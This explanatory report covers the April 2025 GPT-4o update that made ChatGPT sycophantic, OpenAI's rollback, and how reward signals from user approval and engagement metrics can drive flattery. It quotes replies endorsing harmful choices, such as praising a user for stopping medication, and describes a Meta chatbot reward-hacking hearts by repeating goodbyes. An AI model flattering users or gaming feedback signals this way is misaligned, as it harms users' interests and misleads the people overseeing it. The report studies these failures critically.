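# User well-being and engagement as aims for ChatGPT after the 2025 GPT-4o rollback

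## The April 2025 update and the question it raised

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to reply to what people type, and OpenAI changes that model several times a year. In spring 2025 most users got GPT-4o. An update released on April 24 and 25 made it sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests by flattering them, agreeing with them, or endorsing feelings and plans that could harm them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Over the following months it made several public statements about what ChatGPT is for, including that it cares less about how much time people spend in the product than about whether they got what they came for. It is less clear whether those statements govern how OpenAI trains and releases its models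 or express a hope about the product.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to attract little attention. In its release notes for April 25, it listed better handling of saved memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality.

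A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) set out the sequence of events. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night, April 27, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly without replacing the model. Altman posted the same night that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to VentureBeat (2025). On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, according to Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

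OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a longer postmortem on May 2. The first described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The rollback restored a version of GPT-4o that still had the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, traced that version to late March. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates included the March update. OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026.

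### What the model wrote

Most of the evidence about individual answers is screenshots that users posted on X and Reddit. One user made up a version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley, and told ChatGPT that they had sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. CNN (2025) reported that ChatGPT told the user they had prioritized what mattered most to them in the moment, and that this was not wrong, "it's just revealing". Another user proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and praised the plan's production, safety and marketing, in a reply that the programmer Willison (2025) excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The user said ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in it.

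In a more serious exchange that VentureBeat reprinted, the user wrote that they had stopped taking their medications and left their family because the family was behind radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

The account that posted that last exchange often criticises AI companies, and a follow-up article by VentureBeat (2025) described the user as pretending to hold the delusions. An editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so one prompt can produce quite different replies, and OpenAI was also changing the system prompt during those days. The screenshots therefore show that the model could produce such replies, but not how often it did.

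OpenAI's description is better evidence that the problem was general. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". This is broader than the usual sense of sycophancy in research. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on training models from human ratings, uses the term for affirming a user's stated or implied stance when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. A model can fuel a user's anger without affirming anything false.

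OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if only one user in ten thousand had received an answer of this kind, that would have been 50,000 people a week. By September 2026 the company put the figure at 1.2 billion, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026).

### How OpenAI trains and releases an update

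Between May 2024 and the postmortem, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o that changed its personality and helpfulness. Each began with a pre-trained base model, which has learned to continue a text but not yet to behave as an assistant. In the postmortem, OpenAI described the two stages of training that follow.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, called a reward signal, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals together, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written principles, and whether users like it.

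How much each signal counts matters as much as which signals are used. In an invented example, two answers to a tax question are scored from 0 to 1 for correctness and for how much users like them. A dry, accurate answer gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for liking, while a friendly answer with a mistake gets 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness counts three times as much as liking, the accurate answer wins by 0.775 to 0.6. If the two count equally, the friendly answer wins by 0.7 to 0.65, and training pushes the model toward answers like it, even though nobody has told the model to make mistakes. In April, a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped shift a balance of this sort.

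Engineers test many small adjustments separately before combining them in one model. Each of the April changes had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early view was that the combination made the model sycophantic.

A finished candidate then went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for usefulness.
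- Hands-on testing, in which experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it comes across. OpenAI's informal name for this is a "vibe check".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch. These dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for invented facts and deception as well, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.
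- An A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one.

None of OpenAI's checks before it launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o measured sycophancy. The offline results looked good and users in the A/B test liked the update, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

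Accounts differ on how well testers understood the problem. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to validate users in over-the-top language. Citing three employees, they also reported that the team opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss the sycophancy. If OpenAI's account is right, the company lacked a way to recognise the fault, and better tests would fix that. But if the employees are right, people had recognised the fault and the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Better tests would not be enough in that case, since someone would still have to act on a bad result.

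### Two kinds of public document

OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic. The company first published the Model Spec in 2024 and released a major revision in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described it then as a document that "defines how we want our AI models to behave". The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority so that a model can settle conflicts between what OpenAI, a software developer and a user ask of it. The edition in force when the update shipped, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dates from April 11, two weeks earlier. It acknowledged that "our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

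A system card is a safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. In the card for GPT-5.6, a model from 2026, OpenAI called it a detailed report of the work done to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before deployment. Most of the results come from offline evaluations, as OpenAI (2026) noted in the card for GPT-5.5, so they describe a model's behaviour on test prompts more than in daily use. In May 2025 the company described system cards as being for big launches, and users learned of the April update from a paragraph in the release notes. By November 2026 the practice had widened, and the list on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included addenda and entries for updates to existing models.

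The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and a system card reports some of what OpenAI found when testing a model. Neither document explains what happens when users enjoy a model that doesn't behave as intended.

### What would make it a target

The rollback also revived an older worry about consumer technology. Critics compared GPT-4o's flattery with social media algorithms that increase engagement, meaning how much people use a product, in ways that harm users. OpenAI responded on August 4, 2025, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*: "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well."

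"Goal" can mean a good deal or very little. One hospital may hang a sign reading "Patients first" in its lobby. The staff may believe it wholeheartedly, yet no event in an ordinary week would count as failing it, and the surgeons' schedule would look the same without it. Another hospital counts infections after surgery, cancels planned operations once they pass two in a hundred, accepts the lost income, and publishes the counts. Only the second hospital has a target in the sense that matters for OpenAI's statements. That sense has four conditions. They are a working definition adopted for this inquiry, and OpenAI has neither proposed nor accepted them:

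1. The aim is definite enough that the company could miss it.
2. It enters into decisions about training or launches.
3. It prevails when it conflicts with growth or revenue.
4. Outsiders can check it.

OpenAI uses the word more loosely. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "a target for where we want model behavior to go", usually set zero to three months ahead. Such a target gives a direction, so a model can lag behind it without anyone having broken a promise.

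An experienced reviewer's judgment is definite enough to meet the first condition without a number, provided the reviewer can answer "no" and someone records the verdict. If a number were required, well-being would fail the test from the start, because nobody has a measure of it as simple as an infection count.

A principle can be written down without influencing training or launches. In April 2025, the Model Spec included a principle against sycophancy, but the launch process had no evaluation for it. The principle could still have shaped the model through training, but no one measured whether it had before the release.

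Priority over growth is the hardest condition to observe, because a company's interests and its users' interests often coincide. A helpful answer may both please the user and sell a subscription, so only cases where the interests conflict can show which aim ranks higher. The April launch comes close to such a conflict, and in it the company gave more weight to users' favourable reaction than to testers' unease. The quick withdrawal is weak evidence that well-being came first, because users were by then complaining loudly in public, and a company that cared only about its reputation would have done the same.

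Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a July brief by former government technologists, found that OpenAI had neither disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide when a model is ready nor arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes. Users did catch the April update, but they may not be a dependable check, because more skilful flattery would be harder to notice. VentureBeat reported that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o's sycophancy because the model was so bad at it.

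An aim can meet all four conditions and still be a poor one. The hospital with the infection limit could keep its rate down by turning away frail patients, and a chatbot company could do well on a well-being measure that leaves out much of what makes a life go well. The conditions test only whether an aim affects what the company does. Training is the natural place to look first for that effect, since OpenAI has disclosed which reward signal it added before the April update.

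## How user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

When a user clicks thumbs-up under an answer, or picks the better of two answers, OpenAI learns whether the user approved at that moment. This immediate approval can differ from how satisfied the user is later, and from whether the answer did the user any good. Suppose ChatGPT tells a student that her weak cover letter is excellent, and she clicks thumbs-up. After ten rejections she may think less of that answer, or she may blame the job market and stay satisfied with ChatGPT for years. In both cases the answer did nothing to improve her letter, but OpenAI has a record only of her thumbs-up.

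Users who rate responses may also differ from those who don't. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages, and that the hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for ChatGPT when it explained what had gone wrong.

### OpenAI's account of the cause

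Besides the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, the April update included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. In its postmortem of May 2, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it believed these changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had held sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

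OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It did not explain what the primary signal was, how much weight each signal had, or how much each change had contributed. It also did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the sycophancy went away, the experiment that would come closest to settling the question.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation in The New York Times that November. OpenAI's teams met on the Monday after the launch, reviewed what had gone into the update, and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

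The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may well have made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but something else must have started the problem. The March version that OpenAI restored was already sycophantic, and OpenAI didn't introduce the signal until April.

OpenAI's older practice of training on user approval may well have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), reported that an internal shift toward relying on user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. The blogger ziyunli quoted further passages from the story, in which people involved in the training described the method. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. OpenAI called this LUPO internally, for "local user preference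 optimization". Prerelease versions trained heavily this way did little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept relying on the method in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI's statements make it unclear how new its use of thumbs ratings was. On April 29, it said that it uses the ratings, among other things, to teach its models. Three days later, it described them as an additional signal in this update. Willison was surprised that this signal appeared to be new, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. The statements could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, such as to choose examples for fine-tuning.

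### How small changes tip the balance

A simple model with invented numbers shows how several harmless-looking changes could add up to a sycophantic one. Let *w* be the weight on approval, between 0 and 1:

Reward = (1 − *w*) × primary + *w* × approval

In a hypothetical example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer's reward is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The flattering answer earns the higher reward when *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

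| Weight on approval (*w*) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.692 | 0.644 |
| 0.40 | 0.680 | 0.660 |
| 0.44 | 0.668 | 0.676 |

Suppose *w* starts at 0.36 and engineers are testing two changes, each of which raises it by 0.04. With either change alone, *w* is 0.40 and training still favours the candid answer, so each change passes. With both changes together, *w* is 0.44 and training favours flattery.

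The tipping point can also change. It equals the candid answer's lead on the primary signal divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead on approval, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43. If memory lets the model tailor its flattery to the user, raising approval of the flattering answer from 0.9 to 1.0, the tipping point falls to 0.375. An unchanged weight of 0.40, which was safe before, is then too high.

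In real training, no single value of *w* tips every prompt toward flattery, because each prompt has its own candid and flattering answers with their own scores. As *w* rises, the flattering answer scores higher on more prompts. Training also shifts the probability of an answer gradually. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an idealised formula in which training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards.

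If a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, the odds of endorsement are 1 to 4. If endorsing answers score 0.5 higher than correcting ones and β is 2, those odds are multiplied by *e*, about 2.7, and the model now endorses the belief 40% of the time. In this idealised picture, approval strengthens a tendency the model already has, so a model that never endorsed the belief would be unaffected because its odds would stay at zero.

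### Whether people reward flattery

The standard explanation for sycophancy, which dates from 2023, is that language models learn to agree with users from the human judgments used to train them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied such judgments that year. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports their finding that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

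Later work found that reward models, programs that learn from human judgments to score answers, score sycophantic answers higher on only some prompts. The same paper tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, the researchers compared the scores of 64 answers that endorsed the mistake with those of 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on that 30 to 40% of prompts and less often on the rest. A behaviour test that averages over all prompts could therefore show no problem while the model gets worse on a large minority of them.

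Agreeing with the user is also often correct, which many studies of sycophancy overlook. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three public collections of human preferences. They scored how far each answer validated the user, then compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer, the preferred answer validated the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for validation came from cases where the user was right.

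That weakens the idea that people simply like flattery. But the most worrying figure comes from Chatbot Arena, where real users judge answers to prompts they typed themselves, and which is the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT's ratings. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Someone who asks ChatGPT to confirm that they were right to cut off a friend may be making such a claim.

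These figures fit a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. In ChatGPT, a thumbs-up always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. People who hold a mistaken belief will tend to see an answer that agrees with it as accurate. They may therefore click thumbs-up to reward accuracy, even if they don't enjoy flattery.

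The comparison is a weak test of the conjecture because the collections differ in their questions and instructions as well as raters. HH-RLHF also had the largest gap overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on the preferences they analysed.

### A live experiment at Meta

Han and colleagues did train on user reactions, and their study is the closest published case to what OpenAI described. They trained a model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. These weights don't correspond to *w* above, because each reward had its own set of prompts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

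Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the high one. Hearts are rare, so the larger increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 answers. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the moderate weight and by 16% with the high one. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

It also said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the high weight. That version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers did not want.

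GPT-4o erred in the other direction in April. OpenAI's testers found it too eager to keep the conversation going, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. So training on approval can produce different faults depending on when and why people click, which engineers may discover only afterwards. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so we can't tell from their experiment whether hearts made the chatbot endorse more false claims. But they found that their heart-predicting model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it would have done little to discourage false claims.

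### Evidence on memory

OpenAI's suspicion about memory has gained support since 2025. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, about 3,300 messages written to draw out unwarranted agreement, then repeated the test with a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message. The profile raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. Every model got worse, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to information about the user, not just to extra text.

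The users were invented and the messages deliberately difficult, so the figures do not measure how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. They also cover only what a deployed model does with a user's profile. OpenAI never specified whether memory had affected the April model during training, after deployment, or both.

### How the update passed review

Hill and Valentino-DeVries described how OpenAI put users' reactions ahead of its testers' doubts. Engineers produced many versions of GPT-4o, chose a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected, but "performance metrics won out over vibes".

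The metrics were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval, and a model that has learned to do this by flattery will score well on any test that measures approval. Choosing the favourite from several versions adds to the problem because it selects again for what users like. The A/B test was good evidence of which version users liked, but weak evidence that the version was good for them.

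Han and colleagues faced the same difficulty and described a partial solution. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, their model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in how many hearts real users gave. They proposed using the predictions to decide which versions to release, but only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety, because the predictions alone would mostly favour a positive tone.

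OpenAI had no separate check of that kind for sycophancy. The company said its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and its researchers were studying related problems such as mirroring, in which a model imitates the user. None of that work was part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI was working on a sycophancy test and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

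Steven Adler, who had worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, was glad that the company had plainly admitted it did not test for sycophancy. He hoped it would test for every goal in the Model Spec. In April, a test would at least have given the testers a measurement to support their concerns. They had only a feeling to set against favourable results from real users, so it is easy to see why OpenAI released the update anyway.

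### Whether to keep training on user feedback

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote the company's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback. He welcomed the postmortem but thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all: "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong." Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, argued that a model that finds a way to cheat on mathematics problems produces some bad mathematics, but one trained on users' reactions will look for ways to manipulate the users.

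There are good reasons to keep using user feedback. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and feedback from hundreds of millions of users can reveal failures that no test set contains. Han and colleagues added that the usual alternative, expert raters who follow a company's guidelines, optimises for what researchers think people want, which may differ from users' own priorities.

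Removing user ratings from training would not eliminate sycophancy either. Many companies now have one language model grade another's answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how this can also cause sycophancy. They asked a model to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". When the researchers trained a small model on instructions for 20 such qualities, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it. Qualities picked at random moved the results in both directions.

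OpenAI continued to use user feedback after the rollback. In December 2025, with Google gaining on the company, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues. They reported that he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from its popularity with users. Some evidence supports that view. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Rates of unwarranted agreement among the 14 models in the 2026 comparison also ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% without any user profile, so a developer can evidently bring the rate close to zero, at least on a test like this one. OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight it gave user feedback in GPT-5, so it is unclear whether the company made that feedback safer to use or relied on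 it less.

Researchers have suggested several ways to keep training on ratings while limiting sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the example above, where endorsement rose from 20% to 40%, a penalty of 0.5 would bring it back to 20%. This method provably changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible, but only if the developer can detect endorsement reliably, and a model trained to score well may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Han and colleagues suggested counting hearts only when an answer is already helpful enough, so that hearts can't make up for a bad answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommended more representative raters and a better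 balance between cases that call for agreement and those that call for correction.

### Long-term satisfaction as a replacement

On April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its first proposed remedy was to revise its methods "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

One possible measure is whether users come back. This is easy to collect, but it would not have stopped the April update, since HH did well on it. Coming back also tends to go together with approval. Han and colleagues found that when new users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts to a share of messages 10 percentage points higher on their first day, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for a similar increase in thumbs-down. These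 are correlations, and people who like a chatbot may both give more positive reactions and return more often. Still, a measure that tracks approval will do little to correct for it. Han and colleagues also warned that retention is much harder to predict than a reaction to a single answer. A user who returns after a week has read dozens of answers, and the data don't show which of them mattered.

OpenAI could instead ask people later. A month after the student's question about her cover letter, ChatGPT could ask whether the advice had helped. This would be clearly better than the click where users eventually find out that an answer was bad, as they do with job applications, exams and computer code. But it would be slow, and it would miss people who had given up on ChatGPT. A model that talks to the student every day could also keep her rating high by blaming the employers. And many of the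 answers that caused alarm in April concerned matters where users may never find out whether the answer was bad. A user who hears from ChatGPT that a family quarrel was everyone else's fault may still not be speaking to the family a year later, yet be just as pleased with the answer.

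## What engagement measures and how OpenAI uses it

In a statement on August 4, 2025, OpenAI gave its fullest public account of what should count as success instead of immediate approval. The company wrote that "instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks," it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI still tracks whether people return each day, week or month, and treats this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

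OpenAI dropped some measures of engagement but kept another, return visits. If people return more often, their total time can rise even when each visit is shorter. Someone who goes from two 20-minute visits a week to five 10-minute visits spends 50 minutes a week instead of 40.

### Five measures and two users

OpenAI's statements and reporting on the company mention five measures of use: time spent, messages sent, return rate, completed tasks and subscriptions. These measures can diverge widely. For example, over a month, a freelancer might ask ChatGPT how to deduct the cost of her home office, get a correct answer and file her tax return, while a man might chat with it for 45 minutes every night, on evenings he used to spend with friends.

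| Measure | Freelancer | Nightly user |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 12 minutes | 22.5 hours |
| Messages sent | 6 | 900 |
| Days with a visit | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Task completed | Yes | No definite task |
| Subscription | None | $20 |

Every measure except task completion makes the man look like the greater success. If OpenAI ignores time, return and subscription still favour him.

OpenAI said it cares more about task completion, which is the hardest of the five to record. When the freelancer closes the window, ChatGPT's logs may look the same whether she has solved her problem or given up. OpenAI wrote in August that it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", but it did not name a measure.

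Many conversations also have no clear task. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reported OpenAI data showing that work fell from 51.6% of consumer requests to 32.2% and that advice overtook writing. A request for advice about a marriage may have no obvious end, unlike a request to shorten an email.

How often people return is easy to count, but companies often track it through daily active users, the number of people who use a product on a given day. That number can rise because more people use the product or because the same people use it more often. Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on 3.5 days each. About 400 million then use it on an average day. OpenAI could raise that by 5% by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits, or by getting its existing users to come on 3.675 days a week, roughly one extra day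 every six weeks.

### From return to benefit

OpenAI also gave a reason to think that its interests and its users' interests coincide. "Our goals are aligned with yours," it wrote in August. If ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe "for the long haul". With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. People come back to, and pay for, things that help them.
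2. So when people come back to ChatGPT or pay for it, it has probably helped them.
3. OpenAI does better when people come back and pay.
4. So OpenAI does better by helping people, and its interest matches theirs.

Coming back to something is a sign that it helps only when people seldom come back to things that don't help. It is plausible that people come back to what helps them, but gamblers also go back to slot machines that lose them money, and some wish they didn't.

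The conclusion also needs more than a general link between return and benefit. OpenAI makes decisions about changes to ChatGPT, so it needs to know whether a change that brings people back more often also helps them more. Busy restaurants may serve better food than empty ones on the whole, but a restaurant could attract more customers by adding sugar to everything, without improving the food. The April 2025 update did well on daily return in testing, but it may not have helped people more.

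### When people do what they would rather not

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analysed the problem mathematically. They had social media in mind, and assumed a company that wants its users to be happy but can see only their behaviour. They compared the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

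The authors treat each user as two decision-makers. One is reflective, looks ahead, and has the preferences that the authors count as the user's own. The other is impulsive and reacts only to the item at hand. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
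- *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers an impulse to take another. The authors call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. During the first, the user gains *v̄* − *W* per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to trigger the impulse. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs the user *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

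Expected use = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected net value = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective side also decides whether to visit at all. If the expected net value is below zero, the user stays away.

For example, let *v̄* be 1.5, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.9. With no moreishness, the user takes ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a net value of 5. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

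| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None | User stays away |

Between *p* = 0 and *p* = 0.8, use rises by 40% while the user's valuation of the visit falls by 80%. The company sees use rise steadily until the user suddenly quits, which the authors compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises use leaves the user with a net value of zero.

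The company could also have reached 14 items by making its content interesting for longer. If *q* rises to about 0.93 and *p* stays at zero, the user takes 14 items and gains 7. An A/B test that compared only visit length would rate the two versions equally, although this one is worth seven times as much to the user.

Making content more moreish can benefit users, because what tempts people may also be what they enjoy. Suppose the average value of an item rises with moreishness, *p*, so that *v̄* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The net value of a visit then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and afterwards falls, reaching zero when *p* is close to 0.9, while use rises throughout. A company that starts with a dull product could therefore do its users good for some time by following engagement, but data on visit length would not show when it had gone too far.

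Users normally have to type something to continue a ChatGPT conversation, which probably makes it less tempting to keep using than a feed of videos that play automatically. But ChatGPT can end an answer with an offer to do more, which the user can accept with one word. The Decoder noted that ChatGPT often responds to a single request with several follow-up suggestions, and treated this as an engagement tactic. It can be one, though a freelancer might need a suggestion to check the filing deadline.

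### Whether return is better evidence than time

The theory gives OpenAI some support for dropping time spent as a measure and keeping whether users return. Impulse may prolong a visit, but the user's reflective side decides whether to visit, and it takes into account the time that the user will waste. People who come back therefore expect to gain something overall.

People have many good reasons to use ChatGPT every day. A teacher may plan lessons with it, or a new immigrant may use it to understand letters from the authorities. People can also switch easily to a competitor, so a useless product should lose them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reported that, over time, people had used ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task, as one would expect if they were discovering new uses for it.

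Still, OpenAI can infer from a user's return only that another visit seems worth making. In the example above, the user comes back whether a visit is worth 5 or 1, so a company could take away most of the benefit to users before its return rate fell. Users also have to be able to estimate the benefit. If ChatGPT has convinced a man that his business plan is brilliant, he will expect more from his next visit than he should.

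People may also open ChatGPT out of habit, without deliberating, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave out. They also note that their notion of moreishness does not fully capture addiction, in which past use changes how much a person gets from using again or from stopping.

Their theory also treats *W*, the value of the user's alternatives, as fixed, but it may not be for the man who chats every night. Suppose a visit is worth 1 to him, as in the table at *p* = 0.8, when he could be out with his friends instead. After he has turned them down for months, they stop calling, and *W* falls from 1 to 0.5. The same visit is now worth 8. ChatGPT has not improved, but he has much more reason to return, and his return rate would make the change look like a success.

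Kleinberg and colleagues argue that companies can learn more by combining a theory of behaviour with even small amounts of other data. OpenAI might collect such data by asking a sample of users whether they were glad they had spent the evening using ChatGPT.

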